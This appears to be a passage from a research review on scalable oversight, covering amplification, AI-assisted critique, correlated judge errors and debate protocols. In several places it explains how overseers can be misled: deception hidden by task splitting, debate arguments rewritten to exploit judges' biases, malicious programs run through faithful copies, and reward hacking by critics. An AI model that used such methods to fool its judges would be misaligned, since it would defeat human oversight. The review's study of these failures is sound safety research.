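Saunders distinguishes two versions of amplification. In high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much as they can. Developers could try some version of this now, but a single misled person could mislead others. In low-bandwidth oversight, people see only inputs from a small set that developers can check, and pass everything else along unopened.

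Developers could record a person's answer to every input in such a set and then replace the person with a lookup table, which would leave no live judge to mislead. Reviewers could check the table in advance. Filling a table with 10⁸ entries at 30 seconds per answer would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 400 working years.

The system could then solve only problems that some combination of lookups can solve. Saunders points out that people would first have to work out an explicit method of reasoning, and an AI system trained this way would learn that method rather than really learning to reason from people.

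Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, used translation to show what such a method might lack. Translators know more about a language than they can put into words, and they can use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. Christiano agreed, but proposed splitting tasks anyway. He accepted that the system might eventually know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary, but thought this could be acceptable if it learned to safely use outside sources, including human translators.

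Wei Dai replied that people also rely on unspoken knowledge to understand a request and to be helpful. A group that sees only fragments may take ambiguous requests too literally without noticing that they are ambiguous. If the system tries to learn these skills from outsiders, the original problem returns, because large pieces of a task may mislead them and small pieces prevent them from using everything they know.

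Splitting a task into small pieces may preserve some skills better than one would expect. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at just one pixel. A claim that the picture shows a cat leads to a claim about pointed ears, then one about the angle between two lines, and finally one about a single pixel. He thought an honest debater could win quite easily. This is weak evidence that people can break down at least some visual judgments they normally make at a glance.

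In a later essay, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether a team of people could understand everything an AI system has worked out. He still wants to limit what each person sees, because he expects people to behave badly when they can receive arbitrarily complex inputs. But he acknowledges that the limit removes some of their know-how. It is also hard to tell whether enough remains, because the team would have to judge this without the know-how it has lost.

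### How harmless pieces can add up to harm

Even if no individual sees an attack, the group may do something harmful. In an example from Christiano, one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values. Another then answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound reasonable, but the description is bound to be imperfect, and the behaviour that fits it best might include stopping the user from correcting the description.

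Christiano later suggested asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values. This wording allows for uncertainty about those values, so the answer might be to check with the user. But to choose this wording, the person splitting the task has to understand why the more obvious one is dangerous.

An attacker could also exploit the way the pieces fit together. Another critic pointed out that meta-execution can carry out any computation, so copies that faithfully follow simple instructions could run a program hidden in the input, much as a computer runs malicious software one ordinary instruction at a time. Saunders added that showing each person only a small piece may make such a program harder to detect, because nobody sees enough of the input to recognise it.

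Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still considered the basic approach plausible but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". *Towards formalizing universality* similarly warns that a team may behave badly on unusual inputs even if none of its members sees anything unusual.

### Experiments on splitting tasks

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each of them sees only one step. The test was part of its work on factored cognition, the question of when people who each have very little context can do complex thinking together. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Participants saw neither the review nor the other steps.

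People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Combining people's judgments of the individual steps gave better-than-chance results for arguments with one or two levels of supporting claims. People could identify implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims, even with so little context.

This is encouraging for amplification, but Ought described the analysis as exploratory, and the arguments were tiny compared with those amplification would have to handle. The baseline was also a claim without any argument, so the result cannot show whether people who see single steps are harder to mislead than people who read the whole argument.

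Later work has split tasks between language models. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of doing this. A model either wrote all its sub-questions and answers in one continuous text, or answered each sub-question in a fresh context. A fresh context keeps a misleading statement in one part of the text from influencing the answer to an unrelated sub-question. But the model still has to combine the answers at the end, when a wrong answer can affect the result.

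The most informative recent experiment with people is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into an average of 8.86 sub-tasks and answered them. People recruited online answered the 20% of sub-tasks on which the model's confidence was low, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

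| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

The test covered only 122 questions from eight datasets, or about 15 per dataset, so the individual figures are very uncertain. On the long stories, the system sent only 0.5% of the sub-tasks to people, so the model's own answers probably account for most of the gain. Over the full test set, combining people's answers to the sub-tasks with the model's answers raised accuracy from the model's own 68.9% to only 69.2%.

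The deception results matter most here because they show how splitting a task can hide deception. The task was to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini split up the topic of the conversation instead, so a conversation about gardening produced sub-tasks about gardening advice. Nobody received a sub-task about whether the system was being deceptive, so the deception could go unnoticed without the people answering being fooled.

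Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to keep the purpose of the evaluation in view when it splits a task. This seems sensible, but in low-bandwidth oversight it would conflict with the need to keep pieces small and uninformative. A person told to look for deception in a conversation about gardening already knows a lot about the original question.

More encouragingly, splitting a question into sub-tasks may make people less inclined to defer to the model. When Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers to a whole question, participants improved significantly only where the model was right. The researchers did not find this pattern when people worked on sub-tasks. However, participants could see the full list of sub-tasks, so the experiment did not test what happens when each person sees only one.

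None of these experiments measured security in Christiano's sense. To do that, researchers could let attackers try repeatedly to mislead either one person who reads everything or a team whose members each see only pieces, and count how many attempts they need to succeed. The person and the team should have the same total working time, since a large team could otherwise do better by spending more time on the question.

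To protect amplification, showing each person only small pieces would have to make each round multiply the number of attempts an attack takes. If misleading one person takes 1,000 attempts and each round doubles the number, misleading the group takes about a million after ten rounds. If each round only adds another 1,000, misleading the group takes 11,000 attempts, and a training process could easily make more than that.

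## Do AI assistants protect the evaluator in recursive reward modelling?

AI assistants help judges find flaws they would otherwise miss. But the assistants also invent flaws, and they have not reliably helped judges reach the right verdict. An assistant that learned from human scores may miss the same flaws as the people it is meant to help. None of the human studies described below trained a second system on the assisted scores, so they cover only the first step of the recursion.

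### From one round to the next

In the corrosion example, the person first trains A₁ to list differences in how the two groups of pipes were treated. The person can spot a false entry by turning to the page it cites, but can spot a missing one only by finding the difference in the report without help. Judges will therefore catch false entries more often than omissions, so training will do more to remove false entries.

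Suppose a judge working alone would notice the unequal exposure times 30% of the time. A list from A₁ that mentions them raises this to 90%. A tidy list that leaves them out lowers it to 15%, because somebody seems to have checked already. If A₁ mentions the exposure times in 80% of its lists, the judge notices them 75% of the time. If careless scoring has taught A₁ to mention them in only 20%, the judge notices them 30% of the time, the same as without help, and at any lower rate the judge would do better alone.

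Each time the judge misses the flaw and approves a "yes", A₂ learns to accept similar reports. A₂ may later help the judge score A₃'s review of fifty such reports, and the original oversight then affects all fifty. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant could propose how to divide up an evaluation while another looks for what the proposal leaves out. That helps only if the second assistant can see what the first one misses, but both may have learned from the same person's scores.

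An experiment with AI critics shows how mistakes could pass from level to level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave a model two answers to a question and asked it to criticise them and then give its own answer. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, answered correctly 98% of the time when both answers were right, 56% when only one was right, and 1% when both were wrong. Critics at the next two levels did no better with wrong inputs. Some of these questions may have been too hard for the model regardless of the answers it was given, and stronger models may recover more often.

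### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of long passages. Annotators then looked for flaws in summaries written by the same model, by people writing honestly, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Half the annotators also saw up to eight of the model's critiques.

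With the critiques, annotators found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This doesn't prove they became more accurate, because a misleading critique of a good summary would also lower its rating. The hidden flaws are a better test because the people who wrote those summaries knew what the flaws were. Annotators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted annotators' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted annotators', so the increase did not come only from invalid critiques.

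Even with help, annotators missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The critic had also learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of annotators, and the researchers thought it was unlikely to write a critique that no annotator would have written. The study therefore shows that people benefit from reminders of what their colleagues can see, but it is much weaker evidence about flaws that none of them can see.

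McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

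The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without a critique rated "flawless" answers that badly only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critique improved the review, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Nobody independently checked whether the reviewers were right to agree with CriticGPT.

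### Invented flaws and wrong verdicts

CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also to report a false one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

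When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions covered about as many serious problems as the originals and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones. In Saunders and colleagues' study, too, annotators edited only 15% of the model critiques they used. People seem to be better at removing false points than at adding missing ones, which is the weakness in the corrosion example.

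McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques improve the final verdict. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without running any code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers suspect this is because they generated a great many attempts to find a correct solution but only one critique of each solution. Training also searches through many attempts, so a critic may need a comparable amount of computation to help evaluators.

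### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's work a judge should see. People recruited online judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The assistant, an AI fact-checker, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Working alone, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

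The researchers then compared ten conditions, with about 70 people in each. On those 280 sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy was significantly higher, at 73.3%, only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These people did better than unassisted people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%).

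People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right (84–86%). When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In an earlier talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) warned that higher average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Showing people two opposing AI reports, as in a one-turn debate, neither improved nor reduced their accuracy.

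The quotations stopped helping as the raters gained practice. In a later wave, the same pool of raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and the full report, with its verdict and confidence level, now made them significantly less accurate. Developers therefore need to keep retesting an assistant as their judges improve.

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3%, by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using votes from people who had quotations. Their figures imply that the AI was confident on about three-quarters of the remaining errors, so no person would have seen them. Training a model against this check would favour the errors that the AI confidently accepts. Developers could reduce this risk by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases.

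### Right verdict, wrong flaw

A judge can reject a faulty answer for a bad reason. Suppose A₁ falsely claims that the coated and uncoated pipes came from different suppliers, and the judge rejects A₂'s "yes" because of this claim. A test that counts only verdicts would record a success. But the judge has rewarded A₁ for a false claim, which makes A₁ more likely to invent flaws in sound reports too. A₁ also still has no incentive to mention the exposure times.

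AI judges often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, asked models to criticise two answers and pick the better one, then compared the critiques with human ones. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematics, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. Guessing the solution to an open-ended mathematical problem is much harder than guessing which of two answers is better.

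To test for this, developers need examples with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. Experts have marked where the faulty solutions go wrong. A judge gets one score for telling sound solutions from faulty ones and another for identifying the actual error.

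On one set of medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 out of 1 on verdicts and identified the true flaw 80% of the time. A clinician scored 0.55 on verdicts and identified the flaw 34% of the time. The hardest test used arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. Experts often disagreed with one another about these faults, so some of the failures may reflect ambiguity. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched.

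*FindTheFlaws* tested models and experts separately, but developers could use the same material to test judges working with assistants. If an assistant improved judges' verdicts without helping them find more real flaws, the judges might be following its cues without understanding the error, and the gain might disappear on harder questions.

### Reports that are not independent

If Bowkis and colleagues are right about selection, the mistakes that survive training will tend to lie in blind spots that reviewers share with their assistants, because a mistake has to get past both. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that, even when every report is sound, people may combine the reports as if each were independent evidence.

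Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not pursuing a hidden goal. Together the papers look reassuring. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and the theory is wrong, they all fail. AI-written reports may share more than a theory, since the AI systems that write them can have the same weights, training data and reward model. Human reviewers also have biases in common. Asking an AI to select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols, including recursive reward modelling, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.

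An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a judge thinks a report is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and five assistants check it and find no flaws. Each assistant misses 30% of flaws and never raises a false alarm.

- If their misses are independent, the chance that all five would overlook a flaw is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The judge should be 99.8% confident that the report is sound.
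- Now suppose 20% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all five share, and each assistant independently misses one in eight of the others. Each still misses 30% overall, but the chance that all five overlook a flaw is now about 20%. The judge should be only 83% confident.

A judge who wrongly assumes that the assistants' errors are independent expects a flaw in about one such report in 400, when the true figure is one in six. Adding more assistants with the same blind spot cannot raise the judge's justified confidence that such a report is free of flaws above 83%.

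Sharing an assistant can also make human judges less independent of each other. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper is weak evidence, but someone who saw only the new scores could mistake the influence of a single critique for agreement between four people. Similarly, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns that when people rate notes that add context to social media posts, AI tools that help them may make the same errors as the AI systems that write the notes.

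### Can assistance improve faster than the task gets harder?

Better models also make better assistants, so judges with assistants might keep up with the models they judge. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs.

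Judging a critique may also be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues had 32 people answer questions, criticise pairs of answers, and then criticise pairs of critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques, and a further level brought it to 94%. Part of the gain came from the extra work, since a vote among critiques reached 87% with the same total effort as the 91% result. On harder mathematics, people scored 44% alone, 69% after reading two answers by an AI, and 70% after also reading the AI's criticism of those answers. The AI scored no more than 64%. Adding a second level of AI criticism lowered people's accuracy in three of the four set-ups, though each had few questions.

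Saunders and colleagues did not consider their trend a general law, and they didn't know whether it would continue if both the author and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Judges also need to catch a larger share of wrong answers as a system gets fewer answers right. If half of a system's answers are right on today's tasks and a tenth are right on tomorrow's, the number of wrong answers for each right one rises from one to nine. To keep the approved answers equally clean, judges would have to accept wrong answers at one-ninth of the earlier rate. In Saunders and colleagues' study, assistance cut the share of hidden flaws that annotators missed by about a quarter, from 73% to 55%.

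To test whether assistance still protects judges as systems improve, researchers would have to measure how many wrong answers assisted judges accept before and after a system trains on their verdicts. They would need to repeat this over several rounds on harder tasks, each time also counting the right answers that judges reject and the real flaws they find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using material such as tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and finished research that the models have not seen. They also suggest that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal comparison would be between final systems trained with and without assisted judges, but they considered it too expensive to run.

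### Three ways to make assistants safer

Independently trained assistants reduce the overcounting. In the example above, suppose the developers replace one of the five assistants with one that also misses 30% of flaws, but independently of the others. If all five again find nothing, the judge can be 94% confident instead of 83%, a larger gain than any number of extra copies would give.

A critic that is independent of the writer may miss mistakes the writer knows about. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained one model to both write and criticise. But a critic may know about a mistake and still not report it. On the summaries, their models were better at recognising poor answers than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap did not shrink as the models got larger. Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence, because they may have similar training data.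 Developers should test for independence by planting flaws and counting how often two assistants miss the same ones.

**Rewards for confirmed flaws** make it harder for a critic to succeed by sounding perceptive. The contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques knew which bug they had planted, and they agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned it than about other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But the reward covers only the flaws that people think of planting. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rarer among the planted bugs, so an assistant can learn to overlook some flaws even when its scores are accurate.

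*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a critic extra reward when its verdict is right and its main criticisms match a person's. This worked better than rewarding the verdict alone, but a critic earns nothing extra for finding a real flaw the person missed. Rewarding only the share of human criticisms a critic covered tended to encourage reward hacking, so the reward also has to penalise unnecessary claims. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators criticise a draft description of a video, and a model rewrites the description from their comments. Because the rewrite tests their comments, annotators have a reason to make them accurate and complete.

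**Direct access to the original work** lets the judge look for what the assistant left out. Jain and colleagues' study gave people some of this access through quotations, but the AI had chosen them. Judges could instead read a randomly chosen part of the work and record any flaws they find before seeing the assistant's list of flaws. Developers could then count how many of the judges' flaws the list leaves out. In the corrosion example, some judges would start with the pages containing the exposure times and the graph, and could report the problem even if A₁ had learned never to mention it.

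## Can a scheme tolerate judges who share the same errors?

A scheme can tolerate errors that its judges share if its conclusions rest on enough separate answers that those errors cannot overturn them. Adding judges alone helps little, because people and AI models tend to fail on the same questions. A 2025 proposal lets the opposing debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers. In theory, this works if developers know how often judges are wrong, but that is hard to measure.

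### What a larger panel can fix

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose one question in ten fools every judge, while their other mistakes remain independent. Each judge can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90%. If an adversary asks only the questions that fool every judge, the majority's accuracy falls to zero.

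A milder shared error can do nearly as much damage, because pooling verdicts magnifies it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or making them longer. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. None of the four techniques had a significant effect when tested separately, so the evidence is for the four techniques taken together.

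If judges would otherwise split evenly, a shift of 8.6 percentage points against the truth leaves each of them right 41% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such judges is right 28% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only 4%. These figures assume that the rewriting affects every judge equally and that the judges' errors are otherwise independent.

Only 30% of the people who saw a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. Judges were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may reflect which stories were harder.

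### Varying and rotating the people

Diverse judges help to the extent that they fail on different questions. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of their human debate judges into group votes. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%, compared with about 61% for individual judges in the same data. Most of the improvement over the judges' initial views therefore came from reading the debate. Some of the same judges then discussed the question in groups for three to ten minutes, but their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. The study did not compare diverse groups with groups of similar people, so it cannot show what human diversity adds.

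Majority voting can also lose the benefit of having diverse judges. If ten lay readers and one corrosion engineer judge the pipe report, the engineer may be the only one to question the yearly rates, and would then be outvoted. Developers could instead send any case with a reasoned objection to a second panel. That would take more time, and mistaken objections would delay some right answers.

Rotating judges reduces the reward for exploiting one judge's weaknesses, but not the reward for exploiting errors that all the judges share. If one person judges everything, training can exploit anything that fools that person. With twenty judges in rotation, an input that fools only one of them wins approval about one time in twenty, while an input that fools all of them still wins it every time.

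### Do AI judges fail on different questions?

A model that perfectly predicts human verdicts is wrong wherever people are wrong. Using it as an extra judge makes judging faster but doesn't provide an independent check. AI judges trained in other ways might make different mistakes from people, but several studies have found that AI judges share many of their mistakes with one another.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were wrong together on 51. The study converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

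n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

Using judges from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The leading models were more accurate than open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they shared more of their remaining errors. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. A somewhat weaker judge can therefore be worth adding if it makes different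 errors from the others.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that panels drawn from several model families did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The study suggests several possible causes, including shared training and overly literal reading, but could not determine which were responsible.

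Errors shared between the judge and the system it judges may be even more harmful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. The overrating is strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, which are the models they would usually have to judge in scalable oversight.

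Letting AI judges confer can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss each debate. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

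In seven-judge panels that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges also had different invented backgrounds, so either kind of variety could explain the gain. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve any arrangement.

Panels that mix people and AI are more promising because they combine different kinds of judge. Jain and colleagues' best result came from using human votes where the AI fact-checker was unsure. But people and AI models may share some weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. These debates moved people in the same direction. The researchers did not show people the rejected versions, so it's unclear how well AI judges predict what will mislead a person.

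### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving accepts that judges will share some errors. In the theory of debate, working through the whole tree of arguments gives a safe result if people correctly answer every question at the ends of its branches. In practice, people will get some of these questions wrong, and nobody knows which ones.

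The proposal treats the judge as a noisy oracle H, a source of answers that debaters can consult but whose workings they cannot inspect. It then adds a rule to a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false:

1. The developers choose a distribution of questions, μ, and assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them.
2. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks the questions he wants to reject. He may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions: Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, when x comes from μ.
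3. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to a rejected question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.
4. All other human answers stand.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, and she can win only because people answer some questions wrongly. If the assumption about ε holds, Bob can reject exactly those answers, supply the right ones and win. If her statement is true, Bob can use the same power to insert wrong answers, so Alice needs an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. When both debaters have unlimited computing power and play their best, she wins if and only if she has such an argument.

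Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can reject two. Alice truthfully claims that a new primer slows corrosion. If her argument rests on a single trial, a person must confirm that the trial made a fair comparison, so Bob rejects that question, writes "no" and wins.

Alice can instead cite trials by five separate laboratories and argue that the claim holds if at least three made a fair comparison. People answer "yes" for all five. Bob changes two answers to "no", and Alice still wins three to two.

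The five trials must not share a hidden flaw. If all five laboratories had made the same mistake and people had missed it every time, five human answers would be wrong. Bob could correct only two, so Alice would win with a false claim. The protocol rules this case out by assuming that the share of wrong human answers is at most ε, here 0.2%, and five out of 1,000 is more than that. But if developers have set ε too low, Alice can win this way, and the protocol will not reveal it.

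Bob also needs a practical way to state in advance which questions he would reject, since he cannot list them all. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question under debate. The debaters can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and they reset him each time so that earlier questions don't affect his answers. To enforce the limit on rejections, the developers ask Cliff a random sample of questions and count how many he rejects, which takes no human time.

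Cliff would have to think through a great deal before the debate began. Irving considers building up Cliff's decisions as the debate proceeds, but different branches may need the same human answer, and Irving does not know how to divide Bob's allowance between them. He also says it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

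Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive (the natural distribution) from the questions that reach them once debaters have learned to play well (the induced distribution). Judges who are wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions could still be wrong on most of the questions that trained debaters bring them.

The rejection rule can handle this if Bob's 1% allowance is measured over ordinary questions. The questions people get wrong make up only 1% of those, so Bob can reject all of them, however often Alice uses them. He can also reject any strange question that people never normally receive, because it uses up none of his allowance. Alice would have to build her case from the remaining ordinary questions. If the allowance were measured over the questions actually asked, Bob could reject only 1% of them, even if most had wrong answers.

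However, developers may not know the natural distribution of questions. They can always collect the induced distribution by recording the questions that trained debaters send to judges. Late in training, a careful team could recheck the judges' answers to a sample of these questions, which would give a much better estimate of the error rate in use than a test on ordinary questions. The estimate would soon go out of date if they then used the corrected answers for more training, because the debaters might move on to other questions.

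Bob also has to recognise where people go wrong. If one model plays both sides, teaching it this as Bob also teaches it how to mislead people as Alice. The rule is meant to make that knowledge useless to Alice, but it works only while Bob's allowance covers all the errors she can exploit.

### How would anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, such as on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing ordinary judges with such a team would give some idea of ε if the developers knew μ, but he said that knowing μ is hard.

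Even if the team is always right, developers would need about 1,500 checked answers with no mistakes to be 95% confident that ε is no higher than 0.2%. If the team shares some of the judges' errors, it will also mark some wrong answers as right, and the estimate of ε will be too low.

Irving also suggested that developers raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the task, then reduce it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing". It would give the scheme as much tolerance as it can have while still making progress, but developers would not know whether that is enough to cover people's actual errors.

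Wei Dai also worried that the rule would make hard questions impossible to settle. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and having Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. The answers relevant to that program concern a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice can then win only by proving her claim without the oracle.

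The same thing could happen with human judges. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can reject 10,000 of them. If only 1,000 are about corrosion, he could reject them all and defeat any claim about the subject that needed human judgment, leaving the scheme safe but useless for those claims.

Limiting μ to corrosion questions would cut Bob's allowance to ten, but people may well be wrong about more than 1% of the questions in a difficult field. Irving's reply did not directly address Wei Dai's example. Raising ε until progress stops, as he suggested, would at least show when the problem had become severe.

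Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or judging questions beyond their ability, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. A forum post, *Can we trust the judge*, proposes signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily they accept an answer. For example, a judge who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has about the same underlying ability as one who accepts 98% and 50%. The second judge could accept far fewer wrong answers just by being stricter, while a judge with less ability would need better evidence or help.

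### Where the debate safety case needs good judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument has four main claims:

- Debate training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
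- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers no more often than some stated limit.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below that limit while the system is in use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The claim about wrong answers depends on good human input. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so the sketch requires limits on how far people's judgments systematically differ from the truth, and on how far the model that imitates those judgments during training systematically differs from them.

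UK AISI suggests testing people with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but success there may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. Researchers can look for known biases in those subjects but may miss others. UK AISI's sketch does not specify how much systematic error would be acceptable. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, though it thinks moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research than elsewhere.

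Even correct human answers can support a wrong conclusion. A debater might use a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense in the next. If people see only the individual sub-claims, each answer may be right even though the whole argument is invalid. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but the prover-estimator protocol that the sketch is based on does not.

Errors in human input would weaken other parts of the case too. The sketch depends on evidence that training has explored the strategies that earn high rewards. When judges reward the wrong things, more thorough exploration may only uncover better ways to mislead them. The claim about harm also depends on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between updates, and serious sabotage would require 30 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would take about ten bad actions on average, but if shared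 human mistakes raise the true rate to 5%, it would take about 50.

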